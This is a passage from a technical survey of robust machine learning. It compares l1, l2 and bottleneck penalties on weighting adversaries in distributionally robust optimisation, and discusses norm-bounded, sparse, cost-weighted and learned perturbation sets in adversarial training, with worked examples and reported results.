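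$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta_a\Vert\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\delta_a}\big[|\theta|^2 - |\theta-a|^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\delta_a}\big[2\,a\cdot\theta\big] - |a|^2 = |a|^2.$$

A budget of γ nats is therefore equivalent to the limit $|a|^2 \le \gamma$. A single coefficient of 2 uses 4 nats, or 5.8 bits. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* leaves a constant unspecified in this result, but the calculation shows that it is zero. A wider or narrower prior only multiplies the number of nats by a constant, which β can absorb.

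The derivation replaces the average weight over random coefficients with the weight computed from the average coefficients. This is an approximation because the sigmoid makes the weight nonlinear in the coefficients. With three features of ordinary size, the error is small. With 2,048 features, the random coefficients add noise with a standard deviation of about 32 to the score a·f(x) + b. A score of 2 then gives an average weight of 0.52, while the adversary used in practice, which lacks this noise, gives 0.88. So the trained adversary can separate examples much more sharply than the bitrate-constrained class with the same budget.

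The l1 penalty has a looser connection to bitrate. The natural prior for it is the Laplace distribution, proportional to $e^{-|\theta_i|/\tau}$ for each coefficient. The same calculation then gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \left(\frac{|a_i|}{\tau} + e^{-|a_i|/\tau} - 1\right),$$

which grows like the l1 penalty for large coefficients but is flat at zero, like the l2 penalty. It would not set any coefficient to exactly zero. The l1 penalty itself comes from a different reading of the prior. Polson and Sokolov (2019), in *Bayesian Regularization*, treat a penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior density, which pairs the l2 penalty with a Gaussian and the l1 penalty with a Laplace distribution. Up to a constant, this logarithm is the length of the message needed to state the coefficients to a fixed precision. The l1 penalty therefore measures the description length of one rule, whereas the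 KL measures the cost of a distribution over rules.

### Shrinking coefficients and removing them

In statistics, regression with an l2 penalty is called *ridge regression* and regression with an l1 penalty the *lasso*. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) sums up the usual view that l1 penalties select features and l2 penalties shrink coefficients. The reason is visible in the adversary's first step. Suppose every coefficient and b start at zero, and each feature has a mean of zero within the label. The sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero, so a small increase in $a_i$ raises the weighted loss at the rate

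$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)\,f_i\big] = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f_i).$$

The more strongly a feature rises or falls with the loss, the more the adversary gains by giving it weight. The l2 penalty is almost zero for a tiny coefficient, so even a weak correlation with the loss produces a nonzero coefficient. The l1 penalty grows by β per unit of the coefficient's size, starting from zero, so the coefficient stays at zero unless the initial gain per unit, ¼|Cov(ℓ, f_i)|, exceeds β.

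In this example, an adversary for waterbirds has three features: background (high for land), bird shape (high for an unusual outline), and a noise feature that happens to be high on one mislabelled image. The coefficients in the first column are invented. Without a penalty, real coefficients would tend to keep growing because larger ones bring the weights closer to 0 and 1, so values like these might come from stopping the training early.

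In linear regression with uncorrelated features of equal scale, the l2 penalty multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, and the l1 penalty reduces each one's magnitude by the same amount, stopping at zero. A sigmoid adversary follows this pattern only roughly, but the example applies it exactly, halving each weight under l2 and reducing its magnitude by 0.6 under l1.

| | No penalty | l2 | l1 |
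|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of background | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Coefficient of bird shape | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Coefficient of noise feature | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight of ordinary bird on land (2, 0, 0) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Weight of ordinary bird on water (−0.5, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Weight of unusual bird on water (−0.5, 2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Weight of mislabelled image on water (−0.5, 0, 3) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

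The numbers in brackets are each image's feature values, and b is 0. After either penalty, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1.8, half the original total. Under the l2 penalty, all the images' weights move towards 0.5, but the mislabelled image still has 1.6 times the weight of an ordinary bird on water. Under the l1 penalty, the two have the same weight because the adversary no longer uses any feature that distinguishes them. The bird on land now has nearly three times the weight of the mislabelled image, up from 1.4 times without a penalty.

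### Why the features need a common scale

Both penalties depend on the units of the features. If the background feature is divided by 10, the adversary needs a coefficient of 20 instead of 2 to give the same weights, and the l2 penalty rises from 4 to 400. Multiplying the original feature by 10 lowers the penalty to 0.04. The same limit on the penalty can therefore exclude a rule or allow it with almost no penalty, even though the images have not changed.

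The way features are scaled affects which ones an l1 penalty selects in real data. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to four datasets, once with the features scaled by their standard deviation and once with them scaled by their largest absolute value. On one dataset, triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first scaling all had coefficients of zero under the second.

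The usual remedy is to *standardise* each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a weighting adversary, the features should be standardised within each label, because each label has its own linear rule. The means and standard deviations also need updating during training, since the learner's features change. A learner could even double its features and halve its final classifier's coefficients, which would leave its predictions unchanged but reduce the penalty on every adversarial rule.

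But standardising does not treat rare and common features equally, and rare features matter most here. Suppose a feature is 1 for a share q of the images and 0 for the rest, and the average loss is 2 higher on the images where it is 1. The table gives the feature's pull on the adversary, which must exceed β for the feature to keep a nonzero weight under an l1 penalty.

| Scaling of the feature | q = 50% | q = 5% | q = 0.1% |
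|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.0005 |
| Divided by its standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| Divided by its variance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With standardised features, a β that keeps a feature shared by half the images may remove one that marks 5% of them, even though the model performs equally badly on both groups. Dividing each feature by its variance, q(1 − q), instead of its standard deviation removes this effect. Larsson and Wallin derive the same factors for regression, where scaling by the variance corrects the lasso and scaling by the standard deviation corrects ridge regression. The correction makes the estimated coefficients more variable, which is a serious drawback for an adversary because a feature that marks one image in 1,000 then has as much influence as one that marks half of them. Standardising is a reasonable compromise for the l1 penalty, provided that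 β is low enough to keep the feature that marks the smallest group that matters.

Standardising also makes a pure noise feature as large as the background, which weakens the l2 penalty when there are many features. For example, with 2,048 independent standardised features, the adversary can raise the scores of 50 arbitrary images by 4, with a random error of about 0.6 in each score. It does this by adding up the images' feature vectors, multiplying the sum by 4/2,048 and using the result as its coefficients.

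| Rule that raises the chosen scores by 4 | Sum of squares (l2) | Sum of absolute values (l1) |
|---|---|---|
| Background, with values of −1 and +1 | 4 | 2 |
| 50 arbitrary images | 0.39 | about 23 |

The l2 penalty is ten times smaller for the arbitrary set than for the shared feature, because squaring shrinks its 2,048 tiny coefficients to almost nothing. The l1 penalty is more than ten times larger for the arbitrary set. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses an l1 adversary for a synthetic test with noise features, on the grounds that no sparse rule can separate the mislabelled points.

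The l2 penalty works less well when features are independent. In a trained network, though, many features probably reflect the background. If 16 features carry the same signal, the adversary can give each a coefficient of 2/16 instead of giving one a coefficient of 2, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 0.25. The l2 penalty therefore favours signals that the learner represents in many features, often including an easy spurious one, but it does not by itself stop the adversary from memorising examples.

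### Smoothness instead of a linear rule

An l2 limit also controls how quickly the weights can change between examples. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so two examples whose features are a distance D apart can differ in weight by at most |a|D/4. Duchi and colleagues compare two main ways to impose smoothness directly on adversaries that see only the covariates and need not be linear.

The first uses a *kernel*, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are, such as $e^{-|x-x'|^2/2s^2}$, where s sets how far similarity reaches. The adversary's weights have the form

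$$h(x) = \sum_i c_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad \sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i,x_j) \le R^2, \qquad 0 \le h(x) \le 1.$$

The functions that satisfy the first inequality form a ball in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. If the kernel is the plain product x·x′, then h is linear and the inequality becomes |a| ≤ R. A kernel ball is thus an l2 limit on a richer set of features. The second way is to require the weights to be *Hölder continuous*:

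$$|h(x) - h(x')| \le c\,|x-x'|^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

With α = 1, a weight can rise from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 1/c. Duchi and colleagues rewrite this limit as a minimisation problem that smooths the losses instead of the adversary's weights. The minimisation can move loss from one example to another, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them, and only the loss that remains above η counts. A mislabelled example surrounded by easy ones therefore loses most of its influence.

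Duchi and colleagues tested these limits on simulated regression problems in which 15% of the inputs formed a neglected group. With 5,000 examples and between 2 and 50 features, performance degraded less with the kernel adversary as features were added, but the Hölder adversaries gave better results overall. With one feature, the Hölder adversaries' excess error over the best achievable worst case became negligible as the data grew, while the kernel adversary's stayed high. They point out that the worst-case weighting jumps at the edge of the group, and smooth functions have to approximate this jump. When the real group was only 5% of the data but training assumed 15%, only the Hölder adversary combined with the p-th power mean described earlier still performed well.

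*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* objects that smooth adversaries can still single out mislabelled examples. Whether they can depends on how far apart the examples are. In a dataset of 5,000 examples with two standardised, independent Gaussian features, an example's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.03 away, so with α = 1, isolating the example requires c to be around 30. With 50 such features, the nearest neighbour is about 7 away, and c = 1/7 is enough for the adversary to give one example a weight of 1 and all the others 0. At that setting, two images that differ only in their background, by 2 units, can differ in weight by at most 0.29. The limit therefore allows the adversary to isolate a mislabelled example but prevents it from weighting images very differently based on background alone.

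The objection is therefore convincing for data with many features. With few features and a fixed c, more data makes isolation harder, because the neighbours move closer. Isolation becomes a problem again if the designer lets c grow with the data to approach the exact worst case. The objection also does not apply to every kernel ball. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses small balls in its own theory, and proves that for suitable kernels the pessimism of the solution is at most proportional to the ball's radius.

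### Bottleneck, l2 or l1

A linear adversary for two labels and 2,048 features has about 4,100 parameters. A bottleneck with a code of d numbers needs roughly 2d times as many, since it computes a mean and a variance for each number. Both are small compared with the learner. The smoothness limits take more computation because they compare every pair of examples. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, the Hölder version has about 23 million extra variables.

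*Tuning.* The bottleneck and l2 versions of BR-DRO differ by at most half a point in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so the choice between them can depend on ease of tuning. Across five datasets, the chosen β ranged from 0.005 to 0.02 for the l2 penalty and from 0.005 to 0.1 for the bottleneck, which suggests that the l2 setting transfers somewhat better between datasets, although five is a small sample. The two penalties can be combined, but *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* found that using one at a time made tuning easier.

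*Correlated features.* *Random lasso* (2011) notes that the l2 penalty keeps the coefficients of highly correlated features close together. The l1 penalty tends to choose one and drop the others, as *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves for regression. If the features are near copies, the example weights hardly depend on which one is chosen, but the adversary's rule may differ between training runs. The problem is worse when an irrelevant feature is highly correlated with a relevant one, because the lasso may then be unable to tell them apart, according to *A Stable Lasso* (2025). In Waterbirds, for example, an l1 adversary could choose a bird shape common on land instead of the background. Adding a small l2 penalty to the l1 penalty, a combination called the *elastic net*, makes correlated features more likely to be selected together.

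A sparse rule is easier to read, so a person can check which group the adversary is emphasising. The best evidence comes from classifiers. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaced the last layer of trained networks with an elastic-net layer fitted to standardised features. On ImageNet, about 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate classifier. People then saw pictures of five features used for a class, with their coefficients, and chose which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, while guessing would give 33%.

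The sparse layers also revealed a fault that was hard to see in the ordinary ones. One model for detecting toxic comments had been trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as toxic. Its sparse layer showed that it treated them as evidence *against* toxicity, and adding the word "christianity" to some toxic comments was enough to make it classify them as non-toxic. An l1 adversary should be readable in the same way, but only if people can understand the features. Wong and colleagues used networks trained against a perturbing adversary for the image study because the features of standard networks are often hard to interpret.

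For most image or text classifiers, an l2 penalty on standardised features is a sensible starting point. The l1 penalty or the elastic net is better when there are many noise features or when someone has to approve the rule. A bottleneck is harder to interpret than either, because each number in its code can mix all the features.

### Sparse features in the learner

Sparsity can also protect a learner against a perturbing adversary. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares two ways of compressing images before classification. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) describes each image by its position along the directions in which the training images vary most. Each direction, or component, usually involves nearly all the pixels. *Sparse PCA* adds an l1 limit so that each component uses only a few pixels.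 In the MNIST experiment, about 5% of the coefficients remained nonzero, or about 39 of 784 pixels per component.

The theory covers a linear classifier on top of the compressed image. If W contains the components and u the classifier's coefficients, the score is u·Wx + b, and each pixel's influence on it is an entry of $v = W^{\top}u$. As with any weighted sum, changes of up to ε per pixel shift the score by at most $\varepsilon\sum_j|v_j|$, so a score at a distance m on the correct side of zero cannot change sign as long as

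$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_j |v_j|}.$$

For changes limited in Euclidean length, the length |v| replaces the sum.

Suppose the classifier uses a single component of length 1, and m = 1. If the component is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, its absolute values sum to 28, and the certificate covers changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. If it is spread evenly over only 39 pixels, the sum is 6.2, and the certificate covers changes of up to 0.16 per pixel. The Euclidean certificate is the same in both cases because both components have length 1.

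Sparsity need not enlarge both certificates, although Steunou and colleagues argue that it does. The components of ordinary PCA have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which already gives W the smallest Euclidean stretch possible for components of that length. The per-pixel advantage can also disappear when a classifier combines many components. A hundred sparse components with 39 pixels each could cover every pixel about five times, and v might then be no sparser than with ordinary PCA.

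Steunou and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier in their experiments, so the results do not test the certificates directly. They trained the network on 100 to 200 components from MNIST digits and from greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and frogs. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same with sparse and ordinary PCA. Under the one-step attack that moves every MNIST pixel by the same amount, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was above 95% with sparse PCA and below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2 it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to guessing with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under attacks with many steps. It was smaller when the changes were limited in Euclidean length, as the single-component example suggests, and slight under an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

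Sparse PCA may have helped by dropping pixels that rarely vary in real digits but that an attacker can change freely. The results don't establish this, and the study includes no comparison with adversarial training. Keeping more components improved accuracy on unaltered images but slightly reduced robustness, though the reduction was smaller with sparse PCA.

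## Limiting which input features an adversary may alter

Adversarial training prepares the learner for the worst change to an input within some limit, usually a bound on the norm of the change. The choice of norm affects which features the adversary attacks, and therefore which features the learner can still use.

### One classifier under four limits

Suppose a linear classifier scores an input by $a\cdot x + b$, with four features and coefficients a = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The label y is +1 or −1. The *margin* $y(a\cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as a correctly classified input moves away from the decision boundary. The adversary has a budget of 0.2 and lowers the margin as far as it can.

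| What the adversary may do | Size of the worst change to each feature | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Change every feature by up to 0.2 (l∞ bound) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Make any change of Euclidean length up to 0.2 (l2 bound) | 0.185, 0.062, 0.031, 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Change one feature by up to 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
| Change only the last two features, each by up to 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |

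For a norm bound, the loss of margin is the budget ε times the *dual norm* of the coefficients,

$$\|a\|_* = \max_{\|d\|\le 1} a\cdot d.$$

Under an l∞ bound, which caps each feature's change separately, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, here 5. An l2 bound caps the length of the whole change d. The product a·d is then largest when d points in the same direction as a, so the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a, √10.5 ≈ 3.24. An l1 bound caps the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change to feature i can add at most $|a_i|$ to a·d, so the adversary changes only the feature with the largest absolute coefficient, and the dual norm is 3. The third row of the table gives the same answer as an l1 bound of 0.2, because splitting the change across features never has a larger effect than putting it all on that one. The last row applies the l∞ rule to only two features.

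For a loss ℓ that falls as the margin rises, robust training therefore minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i(a\cdot x_i+b) - \varepsilon\|a\|_*\big).$$

The formula now replaces the adversary with a penalty on the learner's coefficients, similar to the penalties that the previous section placed on a weighting adversary. An l∞ adversary produces an l1 penalty, which tends to set coefficients to zero. An l1 adversary produces a penalty on only the largest coefficient, which tends to spread the learner's reliance over many features.

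For small input changes, the slope of a neural network's loss acts like the coefficients of a linear model. The one-step attack described earlier moves every pixel by the same amount because that is the worst l∞ change for a linear function. PGD takes many smaller steps because the slope changes as the input changes.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on features that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A feature here is any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is *useful* if it correlates with the label, and *robust* if it still does after the adversary's worst change:

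$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0 \;\;\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{d\in\mathcal{D}} y f(x+d)\Big] > 0 \;\;\text{(robust)}.$$

A useful, non-robust feature is correlated with the label, but the adversary's allowed changes can destroy that correlation. For example, suppose two measurements each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.1. An adversarial change of 0.2 moves the first by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers its usefulness from 0.5 to 0.3. The same change moves the second by 2 standard deviations and lowers its usefulness to −1.5. If the adversary may not alter the second measurement, it keeps its usefulness of 0.5 and counts as robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes are allowed, so limiting the adversary also determines which features the learner may keep.

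The same example shows how adversarial training removes a feature. Against an l∞ adversary, a coefficient $a_i$ contributes

$$a_i\,\mathbb{E}[y x_i] - \varepsilon |a_i|$$

to the average worst-case margin. For the two measurements, $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ is 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.2, each unit of coefficient adds 0.3 for the first measurement and subtracts 0.15 for the second, so a learner that maximises this margin gives the second a coefficient of zero. Ordinary training has no ε term and would use both.

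Under an l2 bound, features tend to fade instead of vanishing. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions and find that the robust learner locates the class centres correctly but overestimates the variance. Along a direction with true variance s, it learns

$$\frac{s}{2} + t + \sqrt{t s + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where t grows with the adversary's budget. With t = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, but a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier divides each direction's evidence by its variance, so the first direction loses about a sixth of its influence and the second loses more than nine tenths. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior over features, and the norm determines what that prior favours.

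The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether non-robust features are useful in real images. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Small traces of visible features could explain part of this result. But the network still reached 43.7% in a second version, where all images from the same class received the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

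They also started with unrelated images and adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to each image as it did to a real training image. A classifier trained on the adjusted images without an adversary was fairly robust. When they matched an ordinary network's responses instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

Later work qualifies this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks on non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of a particular trained model and would remain possible even if the learner dropped every non-robust feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that useful features should also be enough to learn good representations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*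 (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a learner that drops them loses legitimate evidence, which would help explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features a robust model drops, using a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training with an l2 bound, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested (how rarely each feature is active). At the two highest levels, a model with ordinary training dropped none.

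The match is exact, but the set-up makes that likely. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average length of an input, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. An attack can therefore be several times larger than a weak feature, which never exceeds 0.2, but it is much smaller than an active strong feature, which is at least 4.7. The model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting a label, so "non-robust" here means weak, and the experiment has no equivalent of a weak feature that is valuable for classification. The result supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about how cleanly a large classifier separates the two kinds of feature.

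### Changes to only a few features

A *sparse* or l0 bound limits how many features the adversary may change, but not by how much. For example, the adversary might be allowed to set any 20 pixels of an image to any colour. Such changes are more like dirt on a lens or a few faulty sensor readings than a faint change to every pixel is.

Finding sparse attacks takes a lot of computation because the set of allowed changes is not convex. If the adversary may change only one pixel, it can change pixel A or pixel B, but the average of the two changes alters both pixels and exceeds the limit. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) notes that the best existing methods need 20 attack steps for every training step. Cutting these to one step lowered accuracy under attack from 36.2% to 0% for plain adversarial training, and from 61.7% to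 31.0% for a sparse version of TRADES.

The drop to zero is a case of *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. In l2 and l∞ training, the usual cause is a one-step change of the wrong size. To test whether this was the cause here, Zhong and colleagues shrank the one-step changes to various fractions of their full size. One network classified at least 69% of the altered images correctly at every size, and 90.4% at full size, but only 77.5% of unaltered images. A stronger set of attacks fooled it on every image. Resizing the changes could not fix the problem because the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels.

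The worst pixels can also change completely when the learner's parameters change slightly, which makes the direction of the next training step jump. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the worst input changes before and after the parameter update. The table shows how far apart two allowed changes can be under the training budgets they list as common on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

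| Bound | Budget | Greatest Euclidean distance between two allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 3.5 |
| l1 | 24 | 6.9 |
| l0 | 360 numbers (120 pixels) | 26.8 |

Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. *Soft labels* replace a label such as "certainly a cat" with probabilities for every class. A *trade-off loss* mixes the losses on unaltered and attacked images,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell(x) + \alpha \max_{d\in\mathcal{D}} \ell(x+d),$$

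so that the part of the bound that depends on the changing pixels shrinks in proportion to α. Soft labels seem to matter more. With one attack step, the trade-off loss alone reached 2.6% under attack and soft labels alone 29.3%. The full method, Fast-LS-l0, combines both with random noise on the training images and reached 63.0%.

| Training | Attack steps | Training time | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 20 pixels attacked |
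|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse adversarial training | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse TRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| Sparse TRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-l0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 mainly saves training time. Compared with the 20-step version of sparse TRADES, it is 1.3 points more accurate under attack but 7.3 points less accurate on unaltered images, so a user who has five hours for training may prefer the slower method. Measured robustness also depends heavily on the test attack. The first network in the table kept 75.9% accuracy under an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS, which uses only the model's outputs.

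### Costs and masks for individual features

A norm treats all features alike, which makes little sense for a table with columns such as age, income and type of phone. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) instead assign a cost, possibly in dollars, to each change to a feature and require the total to stay within the attacker's budget. Costs can differ between features and between raising and lowering the same feature.

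With a cost of $c_i$ per unit of change, the budget defines a weighted l1 ball, and a linear classifier loses a margin of

$$\varepsilon\,\max_i \frac{|a_i|}{c_i}.$$

In the four-feature example, suppose the first feature costs 10 per unit and the others cost 1. The adversary now reduces the margin more per unit of cost by altering the second feature than the first, and the loss of margin falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A *mask* on the adversary is the extreme case, where some features have an infinite cost.

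One can also train the model without any of the features an attacker could change. This fully protects it against the assumed attacker without adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy on three datasets, for detecting automated Twitter accounts, fraudulent payments and loans that will not be repaid.

| Dataset | Changeable features | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without changeable features | Guessing |
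|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | Account age, likes and retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEECIS (payments) | Card type, email domain and device | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (loans) | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Hiding the features barely reduces accuracy on TwitterBot, so there is no reason to train against an adversary there. On HomeCredit, it removes more than two thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Adversarial training is worthwhile only if it keeps more accuracy than hiding the features does, which is not guaranteed. On the payment data, training against an attacker with a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that hiding the three features was better.

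Categories need special treatment because PGD moves through continuous values. Kireev and colleagues represent a category as a row of zeros with a single one. They calculate the cost of a change by multiplying the cost of the cheapest available switch by half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new rows. If the cheapest switch costs 2, moving from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0) costs ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. PGD may also stop between categories, for example at a device that is half Android phone and half iPhone. This method enlarges the set of possible attacks while keeping every real attack within the budget, so training covers all the real ones but also spends some effort on attacks that nobody could carry out.

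Real records are subject to further rules. In financial data, according to *FraudBench* (2026), certain fields cannot change, amounts must stay positive, and the fields of a loan may have to satisfy an arithmetic relation. Kireev and colleagues avoided dependent features and treated the changeable ones as independent, so their method would need extending to cover such relations. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran an attack designed for images on tabular data. Without constraints, the attack greatly changed the distribution of one categorical column and appeared to produce invalid rows. A constrained version preserved the table's structure and took little extra time.

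### Learning the costs from several environments

Limiting the adversary requires knowing how strongly to restrict changes to each feature. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, learn these restrictions from training data collected in several environments, such as different periods or places. They assume that some features relate to the target in the same way everywhere, while the relation of the others varies. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird has a stable relation to the label, so the adversary should mainly alter the background, which can change without making the label wrong.

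Their adversary may move the training examples, subject to a limit on the average squared distance

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,(x_i - x_i')^2, \qquad w_i \ge 1, \quad \min_i w_i = 1.$$

A larger $w_i$ makes feature i harder for the adversary to change. Since no weight is below 1, the adversary is never stronger than one that treats all features equally. Training alternates between training the learner against the current adversary and adjusting the weights $w_i$ to lower the average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two environments.

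In one simulation, stable features determined the target, and the target produced unstable features with noise that varied between environments. The simulation used three environments for training and seven for testing. The table gives the prediction errors in the first training environment and the last test environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also uses the environments but has no adversary.

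| Method | 5 stable, 5 unstable: training | 5 stable, 5 unstable: test | 9 stable, 1 unstable: training | 9 stable, 1 unstable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.824 | 0.272 | 0.580 |
| Adversary, equal costs | 0.282 | 1.165 | 0.300 | 0.596 |
| IRM | 0.287 | 0.504 | 0.306 | 0.394 |
| Adversary, learned costs | 0.324 | 0.458 | 0.290 | 0.294 |

Training against the adversary with equal costs gave a higher test error than ERM. With learned costs, it gave the lowest test error in both cases but a somewhat higher error in the familiar environment. IRM's results suggest that much of the gain comes from having labelled environments at all, and that the learned costs add more when only one feature is unstable.

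The evidence from images is weaker. In a version of MNIST where the link between colour and label reverses at test time, the method reached 57% accuracy, compared with 8.5% for ERM and 50% for guessing. One label in five was deliberately wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit correctly would have scored 80%. The method also needs environments in which the link between unstable features and the label varies. If a background predicted the label equally well in every environment, the method would treat it as stable and limit how much the adversary could alter it.

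### Learning the allowed changes from examples

Fog or a change of lighting has no simple description as a norm or a price list. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set of allowed changes from pairs of images, one original and one altered. They train a generator g that takes an image x and a short code z and produces an altered image. The adversary may then choose any code up to a certain length:

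$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : |z| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

A simple l2 limit on the generator's code thus becomes a complicated limit on the pixels. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, trained to reproduce the altered images while a KL penalty keeps its codes close to a reference distribution. Wong and Kolter prove that if the generator is trained well, the resulting set contains close copies of the real alterations and gives them a high probability. The adversary can run PGD on the code just as it would on pixels.

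They learned a set of alterations from 12 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10, including blur and weather effects, and kept three other kinds for testing. The last column of the table gives accuracy against the worst code of length 10.2 or less, a limit that covers three quarters of the real alterations.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Unseen corruptions | Worst case in the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
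| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Against an adversary in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| Against an l2 adversary | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
| Against an l∞ adversary | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

Training against the learned set lowers the score on unaltered images by only 0.6 points. But training on random samples from the same set does equally well on the first three measures, so most of the benefit outside the worst case comes from the generator. The adversary adds 12 points in the worst case, though that measure uses the same generator as the training, which favours the methods trained with it.

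A second experiment, on labelling materials in photographs under different lighting, had a less favourable result. Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

### From one bound to another

Robustness under one norm guarantees little robustness under another. A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands every change with an l2 norm of up to 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand l∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the usual l∞ budget of 8/255. A classifier that withstands every l∞ change of up to 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand l2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget. Neither guarantee covers changing a single pixel from black to white.

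In practice, some protection carries over beyond these guarantees. The l2 and l∞ networks in the table above never trained on the corruptions, yet they were 12 to 15 points more accurate than the ordinary network on the three unseen kinds. On the other 12 kinds, they gained only 4 to 7 points, far less than the networks that had trained on those corruptions.

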